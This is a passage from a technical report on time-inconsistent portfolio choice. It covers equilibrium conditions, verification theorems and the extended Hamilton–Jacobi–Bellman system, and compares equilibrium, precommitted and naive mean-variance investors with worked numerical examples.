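| Betweenness, constant relative risk aversion | F′(x/g) g / E[X F′(X/g)] | the value g and the average in the denominator |
| Betweenness, constant absolute risk aversion | F′(x − g) / E[F′(X − g)] | the value g and the average in the denominator |

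With the Tversky–Kahneman weighting function, w′(p) is 0.51 for the median outcome, 3.1 for an outcome that the investor has a 1% chance of beating, and 4.9 for one that she has a 99% chance of beating. An extra unit of money in a very good or very bad outcome is therefore weighted at several times that outcome's probability. As outcomes improve, w′ first falls and then rises, so with linear u the local utility function is concave over the lower outcomes and convex over the best ones.

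The other families differ in how the local utility function shifts when the whole gamble improves. Fanning out means that local risk aversion at any given outcome rises as the gamble gets better. Machina showed that this hypothesis accounts for Allais's pattern and three other departures from independence. Weighted utility with ω(x) = 1/√x fans out. Its local relative risk aversion at an outcome of 100 is 1 when the gamble is worth 100, and about 1.17 when it is worth 200. Under mean-variance preferences, local risk aversion falls as the gamble improves, as their indifference curves showed.

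### Inconsistency in one line

Write P_t for the conditional law of final wealth at time t. The investor's plans are inconsistent because she judges small changes by U(x; P_t), and this function moves as P_t moves. Under expected utility it stays the same at every date and in every scenario. (A rescaling by a positive factor would also be harmless, because it doesn't affect any choice. This happens, for example, when g is the certainty equivalent of an expected utility.)

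For the mean-variance investor one can see exactly what moves. Up to a constant, her local utility function is

−(γ/2)(x − m − 1/γ)²,

so she behaves as if she wanted to hit a target that lies 1/γ above her expected final wealth. Suppose she starts with 100, has γ = 0.01 and plans to hold 200 in the stock for ten years. She expects to finish with 260, so the target is 360. If the stock does well and she has 250 after five years, she then expects 330 and aims at 430. Her first self, still aiming at 360, would want her to sell stock at that point, since she is already close. By her new target she is as far away as ever.

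### Deriving the condition for amounts of money

Liang and colleagues derive the condition with the stochastic maximum principle, a method that follows the marginal value of wealth through time. Let π(s) be the amount of money in the stock at time s. The self at time t adds a fixed amount φ to π(s) between t and t + ε, and later selves hold the same amounts as before.

The deviation changes final wealth by the gain on the extra stock,

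Δ = φ [με + σ(W(t+ε) − W(t))].

By the definition of the local utility function, g changes by

E_t[U(X(T) + Δ; P_t) − U(X(T); P_t)],

apart from an error that vanishes faster than ε. Here E_t is the average given what the investor knows at time t. For mean-variance preferences the error is exactly (γ/2)(φμε)², which on a deviation of 100 for one month comes to 0.002.

Now expand in Δ. Let ξ = U′(X(T); P_t) be the marginal local utility at final wealth, the value that the self at t places on one more unit of money in each scenario. The change in g is approximately

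E_t[ξΔ] + ½ E_t[U″(X(T); P_t) Δ²].

The quadratic term, which one would drop in ordinary calculus, has to stay here. The random part of Δ has a typical size of φσ√ε, so its square averages φ²σ²ε, the same order as the expected gain.

To evaluate E_t[ξΔ], one has to know how ξ varies with the stock's movements during the deviation. The investor doesn't know ξ until the horizon, but at every time s she can forecast it as E_s[ξ]. The forecast is a martingale, a process whose expected future change is always zero, because she has already used everything she knows. If the only source of randomness is W, the martingale representation theorem guarantees that the forecast moves only in response to W:

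dE_s[ξ] = Z(s) dW(s).

The process Z is the stock-risk loading of the forecast, meaning the amount by which it changes per unit of movement in W. Over the short period the forecast moves by about Z(t) times the change in W, and the average of the squared change in W is ε. News that arrives after t + ε is unrelated to the gain on the extra stock, so it contributes nothing. Hence

E_t[ξΔ] ≈ φ {μ E_t[ξ] + σ Z(t)} ε.

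Dividing the whole change in g by ε, letting ε shrink and using μ = σθ gives the gain per year from deviating:

φσ {θ E_t[ξ] + Z(t)} + ½ φ²σ² E_t[U″(X(T); P_t)].

The investor can choose φ as small as she likes and with either sign. If the expression in curly brackets were positive, a small purchase would pay, because the linear term dominates when φ is small, and if it were negative, a small sale would. An equilibrium therefore requires, at every t,

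**θ E_t[ξ] + Z(t) = 0.**

When the local utility function is concave, the quadratic term is never positive, so if the first-order condition holds, no self has a first-order gain from deviating, subject to technical assumptions. When the function is convex in places, as under Tversky–Kahneman weighting, the sign of the quadratic term needs a separate check.

θE_t[ξ] measures the reward for holding a little more stock. It is the expected return per unit of risk times what an extra unit of final wealth is worth on average. Z(t) measures the drawback and is normally negative, because a rising stock makes the investor richer and further money less valuable to her. In the running example, the condition requires the forecast of ξ to fall by 2% (θ/σ times 1%) when the stock unexpectedly rises by 1%.

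The mean-variance investor who holds 200 meets this requirement. Her forecast of ξ at time t is exactly 1. A 1% rise in the stock adds 2 to her expected final wealth, which lowers the forecast by 0.02 when γ = 0.01. If she planned to hold no stock, her final wealth would be certain and Z would be zero, so the condition would fail. Putting φ = 200 into the formula for the gain gives 16 − 8 = 8 a year, which matches the earlier direct calculation.

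Liang and colleagues also allow risks that the stock does not carry, such as independent shocks to its future volatility. The forecast of ξ then has a second loading, on those shocks. This loading does not appear in the condition, because the gain from buying stock and holding it briefly is uncorrelated with the shocks.

### The version for fractions of wealth

If π(s) is instead the fraction of wealth in the stock, raising it by φ for a short time multiplies final wealth by approximately

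1 + φ {[μ − σ²π(t)] ε + σ[W(t+ε) − W(t)]}.

The term −σ²π(t) appears because the factor compares two portfolios that both move with the stock. Suppose the stock is equally likely to rise or fall by 10%, and an investor with 100 raises the fraction she holds in stock from 100% to 110%. She finishes with 111 instead of 110 if the stock rises, and with 89 instead of 90 if it falls. The extra bet is fair in money, but the ratio of new final wealth to old averages 0.999 because the loss comes when her wealth is low.

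A change that multiplies final wealth affects her in proportion to X(T)ξ rather than ξ. The same steps then lead to

[θ − σπ(t)] E_t[X(T)ξ] + Z(t) = 0,

where Z is now the stock-risk loading of the forecast of X(T)ξ. According to Liang and colleagues, earlier work on time-inconsistent problems had seldom, if ever, treated the fraction as the decision variable. The proof is harder than for amounts, because the fraction need not be bounded and the standard estimates for stochastic differential equations no longer apply.

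### Recovering the Merton strategy

Under expected utility, ξ is U′(X(T)) whatever the date, so a single forecast M(s) = E_s[U′(X(T))] has to satisfy the condition at all times. For amounts of money this means dM = −θM dW. The solution of this equation, read at the horizon, is

U′(X(T)) = M(0) exp(−θW(T) − θ²T/2).

This determines final wealth in every scenario, apart from the constant M(0), before the strategy is known. The investor's starting wealth fixes M(0). The remaining step is to find the trades that produce this final wealth.

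With constant relative risk aversion R, marginal utility is X(T)^(−R), so final wealth must be a constant times exp(θW(T)/R). Keeping a constant fraction π of wealth in the stock makes final wealth a constant times exp(πσW(T)). The two match when π = θ/(Rσ), which is the Merton strategy. With constant absolute risk aversion ρ, final wealth must be a constant plus θW(T)/ρ. A constant holding of θ/(ρσ) in the stock produces this, and it is again the Merton strategy.

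The version of the condition for fractions gives the same answer. In that version, X(T)ξ = X(T)^(1−R), and the forecast of this quantity has a loading of (1 − R)σπ per unit of the forecast. The condition becomes θ − σπ + (1 − R)σπ = 0, or θ = Rσπ. With R = 2 and all wealth in the stock, the three terms are 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2.

### Why the condition holds only on a diagonal

When g is nonlinear, the self at each date t has her own marginal local utility, ξ_t = U′(X(T); P_t). The forecast E_s[ξ_t] and its loading Z(t, s) therefore depend on both t, which determines the utility function, and s, which determines what the investor knows. Among the pairs with s ≥ t, the first-order condition applies only on the diagonal s = t, because at any later date s a later self chooses the investment and uses ξ_s.

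The order of operations matters here. For mean-variance preferences,

E_s[ξ_t] = 1 − γ {E_s[X(T)] − E_t[X(T)]}.

To find the loading, one holds t fixed, measures how the forecast responds to news as s moves forward, and then sets s = t. If t moved together with s, the expression would equal 1 at every date, so its loading would be zero and the condition would reduce to θ = 0, which is false in this market.

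Under expected utility the forecast E_s[ξ_t] does not depend on t, so a condition that holds at s = t also holds for all s ≥ t. This is why one equation for M could determine final wealth. With a nonlinear g there is a separate martingale for each t, and the condition restricts each one only at s = t. The loading of E_s[ξ_t] at that moment is not enough to recover ξ_t.

The condition is also circular, because ξ_t depends on the conditional law P_t, which depends on the investor's holdings after t, and those holdings are the unknowns. When the drift and volatility are not random, a common approach is to guess that the fraction or amount invested depends only on time. The conditional law is then lognormal or normal, respectively, and the condition becomes an equation for the variance remaining until the horizon, which one can solve backward from zero at the horizon.

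This shortcut fails when drift and volatility are random, and Z(t, t) still has no definite value without further assumptions. One remedy is to assume that Z(t, s) varies smoothly with t. Liang and colleagues could not do this for weighted utility, because the loading changes with t about as irregularly as a Brownian path. They use a weaker condition that relies on the loading splitting into products of simpler processes.

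Liang and Yuan approach the same difficulty through an equation on the space of distributions. Let f(t, ν) be the value that g gives to final wealth if wealth at time t has distribution ν and the investor then follows the candidate strategy. The value f stays constant as time passes and ν evolves under that strategy, which yields a partial differential equation that holds for any strategy. The equilibrium condition applies only where ν puts all its probability on one level of wealth, as it does for an investor who knows her wealth. At any other ν, however, the equation involves the strategy at every wealth level that ν covers, and f at the single-point distribution on each level determines the strategy there. The equation is therefore non-local: one cannot solve it near one distribution without knowing f elsewhere. The corresponding equation in McKean–Vlasov control, where the strategy may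 depend on the whole distribution, is local.

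## What a verification theorem proves

The first-order condition supplies candidates for an equilibrium, but some of them are not equilibria. The condition can hold at a strategy that is the worst choice nearby instead of the best, and its derivation drops error terms that may not be negligible for every preference. Researchers therefore guess the form of the strategy, for instance that the amount invested depends only on time, and solve the resulting equations for whatever the guess leaves open. They then prove that the solution is an equilibrium, usually with a verification theorem, which lists conditions that guarantee a candidate is an equilibrium.

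### Verification under expected utility

The method comes from ordinary dynamic programming. Let V(t, x) be a candidate for the highest expected utility that an investor with wealth x at time t can reach. If she holds an amount π in the stock, V changes on average at the rate

V_t + μπV_x + ½σ²π²V_xx,

where the subscripts stand for derivatives with respect to time and wealth. The Bellman equation requires the maximum of this expression over π to be zero at every t and x, and V(T, x) must equal U(x).

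V then never rises on average, whatever strategy she follows, so no strategy gives expected utility above V(t, x). The strategy that attains the maximum at every moment keeps V constant on average and reaches this bound. This proves that this strategy is optimal among all strategies over the whole remaining horizon.

When g is nonlinear, a verification theorem proves only that no self has a first-order gain from a short deviation while later selves follow the candidate strategy. Another plan may be worth more to the investor at the outset. In the two-year example, holding 200 in both years was worth 116.00 to the mean-variance investor, while the precommitted plan was worth 117.28.

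### The extended Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman system

Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016), in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, extended the Bellman equation to objectives that contain a nonlinear function of an expectation. In the simplest case the self at time t maximises

E_t[F(X(T))] + G(E_t[X(T)]).

Mean-variance preferences have this form, with F(x) = x − (γ/2)x² and G(y) = (γ/2)y². Let m(t, x) be expected final wealth under the equilibrium strategy π̂. In the market of the running example, with π an amount of money, the extended system is

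max over π of {V_t + μπV_x + ½σ²π²V_xx − ½G″(m)(σπm_x)²} = 0,

m_t + μπ̂m_x + ½σ²π̂²m_xx = 0,

with V(T, x) = F(x) + G(x) and m(T, x) = x. The holding π̂(t, x) is the one that attains the maximum in the first line.

The second equation makes m constant on average under π̂, so m is expected final wealth. The new term in the first equation is needed because today's self applies G to her present expectation of final wealth, whereas her successors apply G to their updated ones. Over a short time h, stock news moves expected final wealth by σπm_x times the change in W, so the variance of the movement is (σπm_x)²h. If G is convex, the average of G over the updated expectations exceeds G of their average by about half of G″ times that variance. The later values of V include this excess, and the new term subtracts it. For the mean-variance investor, the excess is the part of the variance that today's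 self dislikes and her successor ignores.

If G is linear, G″ is zero and the system reduces to the Bellman equation. If F or G also depends on the investor's current wealth, as when γ depends on wealth, the system contains further terms that correct for the change in the objective.

The equations have to be solved together, because finding V requires m, m depends on π̂, and π̂ comes from the maximum in the equation for V. For the mean-variance investor with γ = 0.01, the solution can be found by guessing that V and m both equal current wealth plus something that depends only on time. Then V_x and m_x are 1, V_xx is 0, and the expression to maximise is 0.08π − 0.0002π², apart from V_t. Its maximum is 8, at π = 200. Hence V = x + 8(T − t) and m = x + 16(T − t), so with ten years to go a wealth of 100 is worth 180 to her.

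In this form the problem looks like that of an investor who cares only about expected wealth but pays a fee of 0.0002π² a year for holding π, and whose preferences would be time-consistent. Björk and colleagues prove that every problem in their class has a time-consistent counterpart of this kind, but in general one must know the equilibrium before writing the counterpart down.

They derived the system heuristically, by letting the time step shrink in their earlier discrete-time results. Their verification theorem is rigorous and has four conditions. V and m must solve the system. Both must have continuous derivatives, one in time and two in wealth, because the proof uses Itô's formula, the rule for how a function of a random process changes. A strategy must attain the maximum, and the wealth equation must have exactly one solution under that strategy. The random parts of V, m and G(m) must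 have finite variance. Without this last condition, V might not be the value of the strategy, because a process with no drift may still change on average. For example, a gambler with unlimited credit who keeps doubling her stake on fair bets until she wins is certain to gain.

The proof first shows that V is the value of following π̂. It then considers a deviation of length h, whose value is exactly

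E_t[V(t+h, X(t+h))] − {E_t[G(m(t+h, X(t+h)))] − G(E_t[m(t+h, X(t+h))])}.

The first equation of the system implies that this is at most V(t, x), apart from an error that vanishes faster than h. The errors may not stay small over a long deviation, because the new term uses m_x for the equilibrium strategy, and another plan can make expected final wealth respond less to news. For example, the precommitted investor in the two-year example has about 93 more wealth after one year if the stock rises than if it falls, but her expected final wealth is only about 80 higher because she holds less stock after a rise.

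### Random markets and general preferences

The extended system in this form requires a drift and a volatility that are functions of time and current wealth (or other state variables), and an objective that departs from expected utility only through an expectation. It does not cover rank-dependent utility, which depends on the whole distribution. Liang, Xia and Yuan avoid both restrictions. They allow any number of stocks, whose drifts and volatilities may depend on the entire past. They also allow risks that no stock carries, which make the market incomplete. The drifts must be bounded, and the volatilities must stay between two positive limits. The strategies they study are open-loop, so later selves do not react to a deviation.

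Their proof rests on two inequalities. Write P for the conditional law of final wealth X under the candidate, and P′ for the law of final wealth X′ after a short deviation. As before, U(x; P) is the local utility function and ξ its slope at X. The inequalities are

g(P′) − g(P) ≤ M₁ E_t[U(X′; P) − U(X; P)] + M₀,

U(X′; P) − U(X; P) ≤ ξ(X′ − X).

Here M₁ ≥ 0 and M₀ are numbers that may depend on the two laws. Together the inequalities bound the gain from deviating by M₁ times the average of ξ(X′ − X), plus M₀. For an extra amount φ in the stock, that average equals φσ times the conditional expectation of the integral, from t to t + ε, of

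θE_s[ξ] + Z(t, s).

The first-order condition makes this expression zero at s = t. The remaining assumptions ensure that nothing else of order ε survives.

The functional g must be differentiable in the sense that it has a local utility function at almost every point of each line of mixtures, because otherwise there is no equation to solve.

The second inequality holds when U(x; P) is concave in wealth x. Without concavity, the first-order condition can hold at the worst holding. Suppose that the stock has no drift and that the investor maximises the average of X², which makes her seek risk. If she has 100 and holds no stock, ξ is 200 in every scenario and Z is zero. Since θ is also zero, the first-order condition holds. Yet holding no stock is her worst choice. Buying 100 of stock, for example, would raise the average of X² by 400 a year and her certainty equivalent by about 2 a year.

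**A bound on the curvature of g.** If g is concave in the probabilities, its graph lies below its tangents, so the first inequality holds with M₁ = 1 and M₀ = 0. The theorem also allows other values, as long as M₁ stays bounded and M₀/ε goes to zero as the deviation gets shorter. If M₀ were proportional to ε, the bound would allow a first-order gain from deviating.

For each t, the loading Z(t, s) must have paths that are at least right-continuous, and its largest value must not be too big on average. If Z could jump immediately after t, the first-order condition would hold only at the instant the deviation starts and would give no information about the rest of the deviation.

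The integrability condition requires ξ to have a finite moment of some order above one. When the decision variable is a fraction of wealth, X ξ must have such a moment instead, and the expected sum of squared future fractions must also stay below a fixed limit at every date. Otherwise the factor by which a deviation multiplies final wealth might not have finite moments.

For weighted utility in a random market, Z(t, s) is too irregular for the fourth condition. Liang, Xia and Yuan instead require the expression in the first-order condition to be a sum of products A(s)B(s)C(t), up to a positive factor that depends on t. The first-order condition makes the sum of A(s)B(s)C(s) zero at every s, which leaves the sum of A(s)B(s)[C(t) − C(s)]. During the deviation, C moves by about √ε and the integral of A shrinks faster than √ε, so their product shrinks faster than ε. This version of the theorem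 gives a Type II equilibrium, in which the gain from deviating is averaged over scenarios.

### Two kinds of concavity

Mean-variance preferences show why M₀ is necessary. Their local utility functions are concave in money, but the functional is convex in the probabilities because it contains (γ/2)(E[X])². The graph of g therefore lies above its tangents, and M₀ is the distance between them. This distance is the error (γ/2)(φμε)² from the derivation of the first-order condition, where φμε is the change in expected final wealth. It is of order ε², so M₀/ε goes to zero. The remaining conditions are easy to check for the investor who holds 200, whose loading Z(t, s) is −0.4 at every s.

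Betweenness preferences need M₁ instead. Their indifference surfaces are flat, so a law that is no better than P under P's local utility function is also no better under g. The inequality then holds with M₀ = 0 and an M₁ that tends to 1 as the deviation shortens.

For rank-dependent utility, the slope of the local utility function at x is u′(x)w′(p), where p is the probability that final wealth exceeds x, which falls as x rises. If u is concave and w is convex, both factors fall as x rises, so the local utility function is concave. The functional is convex in the probabilities, as in the mean-variance case, but the excess can be small enough. With linear u and w(p) = p², M₀ is the integral over x of the squared change in p, and for constant holdings in the running example M₀ is again of order ε².

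The Tversky–Kahneman function is different because it makes the local utility function convex over the best outcomes when u is linear. If the investor keeps everything in the stock for ten years, the outcome that she has a 1% chance of beating is 4.4 times the median. With u(x) = x^0.88, u′ falls by only 16% from the median to that outcome, while w′ rises about sixfold, so her local marginal utility is about five times as high at the better outcome. A more curved power utility function would move the convex region further into the tail but would not remove it, because w′ grows without limit as p goes to zero, and for lognormal wealth it eventually grows faster than u′ falls.

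| Preference | Graph of g relative to its tangents | Local utility functions concave? | Can the theorem confirm a candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, concave U | on them | yes | yes |
| Mean-variance | above, by a term of order ε² | yes | yes |
| Betweenness, smooth concave F | below, after rescaling the tangent by M₁ | yes | yes |
| Rank-dependent, concave u, w(p) = p² | above, by a term of order ε² in the running example | yes | yes, if the other conditions hold |
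| Rank-dependent, Tversky–Kahneman w | above in some directions, below in others | no | no |

For general weighting functions, then, the theorem gives only a candidate equilibrium. Liang, Xia and Yuan use the first-order condition to recover the differential equation that Hu and colleagues had derived for rank-dependent investors. They leave a verification theorem for non-concave preferences to future work. Hu and colleagues had already verified their solution with a separate argument that uses an inequality instead of concavity.

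### A condition that is also necessary

A failed condition in the theorems so far does not show that the candidate is not an equilibrium. Liang, Xia and Zhang close this gap for preferences whose value J solves

E_t[K(X(T), J)] = 0,

where K falls as J rises. Betweenness preferences are the main example. Let f(t, x, z) be the average of K(X(T), z) when wealth at time t is x and the investor follows the candidate strategy. For a fixed z, this is simply the expected utility of an investor whose utility function is K(·, z). With π as an amount of money, the candidate is an equilibrium if and only if, at every t and x,

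f_t + μπf_x + ½σ²π²f_xx ≤ 0 for every permitted holding π,

where all derivatives treat z as fixed and are then read at z = J(t, x). The candidate's own holding gives exactly zero.

The difficulty in proving this is that J has no formula. The proof therefore never calculates the value of a deviation. Since K falls in its second argument, a deviation of length ε raises the value by at most δε exactly when

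E_t[K(X′, J + δε)] ≤ 0,

and this average is easy to expand in ε. If it is nonpositive for every δ > 0 once ε is small enough, the first-order gain cannot be positive.

The theorem assumes that K is continuous in z, takes both positive and negative values, and grows no faster than a power of wealth. These assumptions guarantee that J exists. The function f must also be smooth in time and wealth, with a strictly negative derivative in z. If that derivative were zero, a small change in the average of K could correspond to a large change in J. The strategy must be continuous in wealth, and the drift and volatility may depend only on time and the current state.

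The theorem does not assume concavity, because the inequality covers every permitted holding, not only those near the candidate's. If f_xx were positive and the investor could hold any amount, a large enough holding would violate the inequality. The maximum in the extended Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman system has the same effect. The investor's choices may also be limited to a closed convex set, such as holdings without borrowing or short sales.

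For expected utility, K(x, z) = U(x) − U(z), so the terms in z drop out and the inequality becomes the Bellman equation. Every smooth equilibrium is then optimal, given the integrability that ordinary verification requires. With other choices of K, the inequality holds at a later time s only for z = J(s, X(s)), but today's self uses z = J(t, x). One therefore cannot add up the inequalities along a long deviation, as one can for the Bellman equation, and a strategy may satisfy all of them and still do worse than the precommitted plan.

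### An equation on the space of distributions

Liang and Yuan treat any functional of the distribution by using the distribution of wealth, rather than wealth itself, as the state variable. Under a given strategy, wealth moves randomly but its distribution evolves deterministically. As before, f(t, ν) is the value of final wealth when wealth at time t has distribution ν and the investor follows the candidate strategy. For each t, f(t, ·) is itself a preference functional over distributions of wealth at time t, so it has local utility functions.

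If an investor who knows that her wealth is x holds π for a time ε and then returns to the candidate, her value is f(t + ε, ·) at the distribution of her wealth at that moment. Differentiating this with respect to ε gives the equilibrium condition

f_t + μπp + ½σ²π²q ≤ 0 for every π,

where p and q are the first and second derivatives, at x, of the local utility function of f(t, ·). For the mean-variance investor who holds 200,

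f(t, ν) = mean of ν − 0.005 × variance of ν + 8(T − t).

At a single point, p is 1 and q is −0.01, so the left side is −8 + 0.08π − 0.0002π². Its maximum is zero, at π = 200.

The equilibrium master equation combines this condition with the equation that f satisfies along the candidate's path at every distribution. A rigorous version of this approach requires an Itô formula for functions of distributions. The standard one, from the theory of games with very many players, applies to functions that are smooth on the set of all distributions with finite variance. For rank-dependent utility, f may be defined only on a smaller set. Liang and Yuan therefore define a weaker derivative as a limit of smooth ones, and prove that the formula still holds if the path never leaves the smaller set. They consider only strategies for which a change in wealth alters the resulting drift and volatility by at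 most a fixed multiple of that change.

They also test candidates at more levels of wealth than He and Jiang do, namely at every level that some permitted strategy could reach.

From the master equation they recover both the rank-dependent differential equation of Hu and colleagues and the extended Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman system, the latter under conditions that seem weaker than the original ones. They also derive a procedure for an investor who weighs expected wealth against expected shortfall, the average result in the worst given fraction of cases. The master equation's generality makes it harder to solve, since the unknown f is now a function of a distribution. In their examples it becomes manageable only after a guess about the strategy reduces it to an ordinary differential equation.

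| Result | Objective | Later selves react to a deviation? | Drift and volatility | What excludes a worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Björk and colleagues | expectation plus a function of an expectation | yes | functions of time and state | maximum over all holdings |
| Liang, Xia and Yuan | general g with the concavity conditions above | no | may be random, with risks that no stock carries | concave local utility functions |
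| Liang, Xia and Zhang | value defined by E[K(X, J)] = 0 | yes | functions of time and state | inequality for every holding |
| Liang and Yuan | general g, if f has the weak derivative | yes | functions of time and state | inequality for every holding |

### Existence, uniqueness and necessity

A verification theorem shows that a solution of the equations gives an equilibrium, but not that a solution exists. In 2016, Björk and colleagues called existence and uniqueness for their system very much an open problem and wrote that they had no idea how to proceed. They also did not prove the converse, that every equilibrium with a smooth value function solves the system. Even for ordinary control problems, the corresponding result typically requires viscosity solutions, which are generalised solutions for functions that lack the necessary derivatives.

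Existence has mostly been proved one problem at a time. For betweenness preferences with deterministic drift and volatility, the first-order condition reduces to an ordinary differential equation, and an equilibrium exists whenever that equation has a solution up to the horizon. Liang, Xia and Yuan give conditions under which it does, as do Liang, Xia and Zhang. In a random market, Liang, Xia and Yuan prove existence for weighted utility if the integral of θ² over the whole horizon is almost known in advance. For expected shortfall, one must also check that the differential equation Liang and Yuan obtain has a positive solution.

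Only Liang, Xia and Zhang have a uniqueness result for betweenness preferences, and it applies to strategies that are continuous functions of time alone. Their necessary condition requires every equilibrium of this form to satisfy the same differential equation. The result does not rule out other equilibria in which the fraction invested varies with wealth.

Recent work has relaxed the need for smooth solutions. According to Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo, general results for objectives that depend on the current state were still mostly of the verification type in 2026. They replace the system of partial differential equations with backward stochastic differential equations. Each of these starts from a random final value and is solved for both a process and its response to news, like the forecast of ξ and its loading Z. The equations make sense even where the value function lacks the derivatives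 that Itô's formula needs. Solving them characterises both the equilibrium and its value, so the theory goes beyond checking a guess. The theory also covers changing discount rates, because one can treat the current time as part of the state. As noted earlier, their results do not cover an investor with a nonlinear g.

Wei and Yong (2025), in *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon*, construct an equilibrium for an agent who has no final date and whose preferences are time-inconsistent because of how she discounts. Without a final date, the equilibrium can't be found by working backward from the end. They therefore assume that the discount rate becomes constant for payoffs more than a fixed time away. The distant future is then an ordinary control problem, and only a finite period has to be solved as a game between the agent's present and future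 selves. They also assume that the state stays random whatever the agent does. An investor who is free to sell all her stock violates that assumption, because her wealth is no longer random once she has sold.

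## Mean-variance investors

So far this report has used the mean-variance investor with γ = 0.01, who always holds 200 in the stock, to test definitions and theorems. Mean-variance preferences are also the case where every type of investor has an explicit solution, so we can calculate how much she loses by being unable to commit.

### A constant amount of stock

At time t, the marginal local utility of final wealth is

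ξ_t = 1 − γ(X(T) − E_t[X(T)]).

Its average, given what the investor knows at t, is 1. The first-order condition θE_t[ξ_t] + Z(t, t) = 0 therefore requires the forecast of ξ_t to have a stock-risk loading of −θ. As news arrives after t, the only part of this forecast that moves is −γ times expected final wealth, so expected final wealth must have a loading of θ/γ. If the holding π depends only on time, that loading is σπ, and hence

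π = θ/(γσ).

In the running market, the candidate strategy is to invest 2/γ in the stock at every date and every level of wealth. The error terms vanish faster than the length of the deviation, so the candidate passes verification even though g is not concave in the probabilities. Basak and Chabakauri (2010), in *Dynamic mean-variance asset allocation*, derived the strategy by dynamic programming and extended it to incomplete markets.

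The same condition covers a market price of risk that changes at random. Expected final wealth is present wealth plus expected future gains. News about the stock can now change both, and the condition applies to their sum. If good news for the stock also raises her expected future gains, the investor holds less stock than θ/(γσ), because those gains already expose her to some of that risk. Björk and colleagues give the formula for a stock whose drift and volatility depend on its price.

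The guess that π depends only on time turns out to be unnecessary. For most preferences, each self has her own forecast to worry about, and the first-order condition restricts it at a single moment. Here the forecasts of different selves differ only by E_t[X(T)], which is a known number from time t onward, so they all have the same loading. The condition then holds at every date for one process, expected final wealth, which must move by exactly θ/γ per unit of W. It follows that

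X(T) = constant + (θ/γ) W(T).

As under expected utility, this determines final wealth in every scenario before the strategy is known, and only one strategy produces it.

Hu, Jin and Zhou (2015), in *Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Linear–Quadratic Control*, used this separation to prove that the equilibrium is unique. The hard step is deriving an equation that holds at each instant from a definition of equilibrium that concerns averages over short periods. They see uniqueness as a test of the definition, since several equilibria would leave the investor without a clear choice and might mean that the definition is too weak.

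The theorem covers mean-variance investors in a complete market, where trading can hedge every risk. The interest rate cannot be random, but the stock's drift and volatility can be. If the drift and volatility are not random either, the theorem also covers investors whose tolerance for variance is proportional to their wealth. It applies only to open-loop strategies, in which later selves hold the same amounts even if an earlier self deviates, so it does not rule out a second equilibrium in which their holdings depend on wealth. *Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Linear–Quadratic Control under Constraint* (2017) derives a unique, explicit equilibrium for holdings that must lie in a convex cone, as they do under a ban on short sales. Such a ban would not affect the investor in the running market, because she wants to own the stock.

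### The price of not being able to commit

The equilibrium holding of 2/γ brings an average gain of 1.6/γ over ten years and is worth 0.8/γ more than holding cash, as in the earlier calculation for γ = 0.01.

The precommitted investor can do better. At time 0 she aims at a target D that lies 1/γ above her expected final wealth. If she keeps that target for ten years, she is an expected-utility maximizer who minimizes the average squared distance between final wealth and D. Such an investor holds

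(θ/σ)(D − X) = 2(D − X)

in the stock, so each unit of money she loses adds two units to her holding. The distance from the target shrinks on average by a factor of e^(−θ²T), or 0.20 over ten years. Since it has to average 1/γ at the horizon, it must be e^1.6/γ = 4.95/γ at the start, and her first holding is 9.9/γ. Xun Yu Zhou and Duan Li solved the problem in 2000 by reducing it to a quadratic one in this way.

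To find what the plan is worth, we can use the efficient frontier, the smallest variance attainable for each average gain. In the form given by Chen and Zhou (2022), in *Naïve Markowitz Policies*, it is

Var[X(T)] = (average gain)² / (e^(θ²T) − 1).

Maximizing the gain minus γ/2 times this variance gives an average gain of 3.95/γ and a value of 1.98/γ.

The naive investor makes this plan afresh at every moment, and in continuous time it is not obvious what she ends up doing. Chen and Zhou let her replan only at dates 2^(−n) apart, and define the naive strategy as the one that produces the limit of her wealth as n grows. With constant γ, she always holds the amount of stock with which a new precommitted plan would begin, 2e^(0.16(T − t))/γ. This falls from 9.9/γ to 2/γ at the horizon, regardless of the stock's returns.

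All amounts in the next table are multiples of 1/γ, so for γ = 0.01 they are in hundreds.

| Investor | Stock at the start | Stock after five years | Stock at the horizon | Average gain | Standard deviation of final wealth | Value at the start, relative to cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 9.9 | 3.0 (median) | 0.9 (median) | 3.95 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| Equilibrium | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.26 | 0.80 |
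| Naive | 9.9 | 4.5 | 2 | 3.95 | 3.43 | −1.93 |

An investor who cannot commit gets a value of 0.80/γ instead of 1.98/γ. With γ = 0.01 the loss is 118, more than the 100 the investor starts with. The loss rises steeply with the horizon T, because the equilibrium value grows in proportion to T and the precommitted value grows exponentially. Over one year the equilibrium value is 0.080/γ and the precommitted value is 0.087/γ. Over thirty years they are 2.4/γ and 60/γ.

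As in the two-year example, the extra value comes from selling after gains and buying after losses. Doing this for a day adds almost nothing, but an investor who commits to a plan does it for ten years.

The naive investor gets the average gain she planned but three times the planned variance, because she never sells after gains as the plan requires. Judged from the start, she would have done better to hold cash, and with these parameters this holds for any horizon longer than about seven years. In 2017 Jesper Pedersen and Goran Peskir proposed a concept of "dynamic optimality" that leads to such a strategy. Chen and Zhou reply that no strategy is dynamically optimal in a time-inconsistent problem, and the last column of the table supports them.

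The precommitted plan is less attractive in practice than its value suggests. If γ = 0.01 and the investor starts with 100, her wealth has a 57% chance of falling below zero at some point during the ten years under the plan, compared with 11% under the equilibrium strategy. To follow the plan, she needs a lender who will finance ever larger purchases while she is insolvent.

She also needs great resolve to follow the plan. If the stock has fallen by 30% after five years (a probability of about 7%), she has 41 left and the plan tells her to hold 1,109 in stock. By her standards at that moment, continuing is worth 75 less than selling everything. The 118 is a loss only by her first self's standards, and comparing the strategies over the whole period requires a different criterion. Vigna (2020), in *On time consistency for mean-variance portfolio selection*, constructs a reward that accumulates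 over time for this purpose.

### When risk aversion depends on wealth

Björk and colleagues call it "economically unreasonable" that the equilibrium holding does not depend on wealth. The objection is not very strong when comparing people, because a rich person may have a smaller γ than a poor one. It is stronger for a single investor over time. If her wealth grows from 100 to 500, her holding of 200 falls from twice her wealth to two fifths of it, although neither the market nor her preferences have changed.

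The constant holding also makes the preference's violation of stochastic dominance more serious. Over ten years, the equilibrium investor has a 21% chance, whatever her γ, of finishing more than 1/γ above her mean. In that range, extra money lowers the mean-variance value. The precommitted investor's wealth stays below the target D, so she never finishes there.

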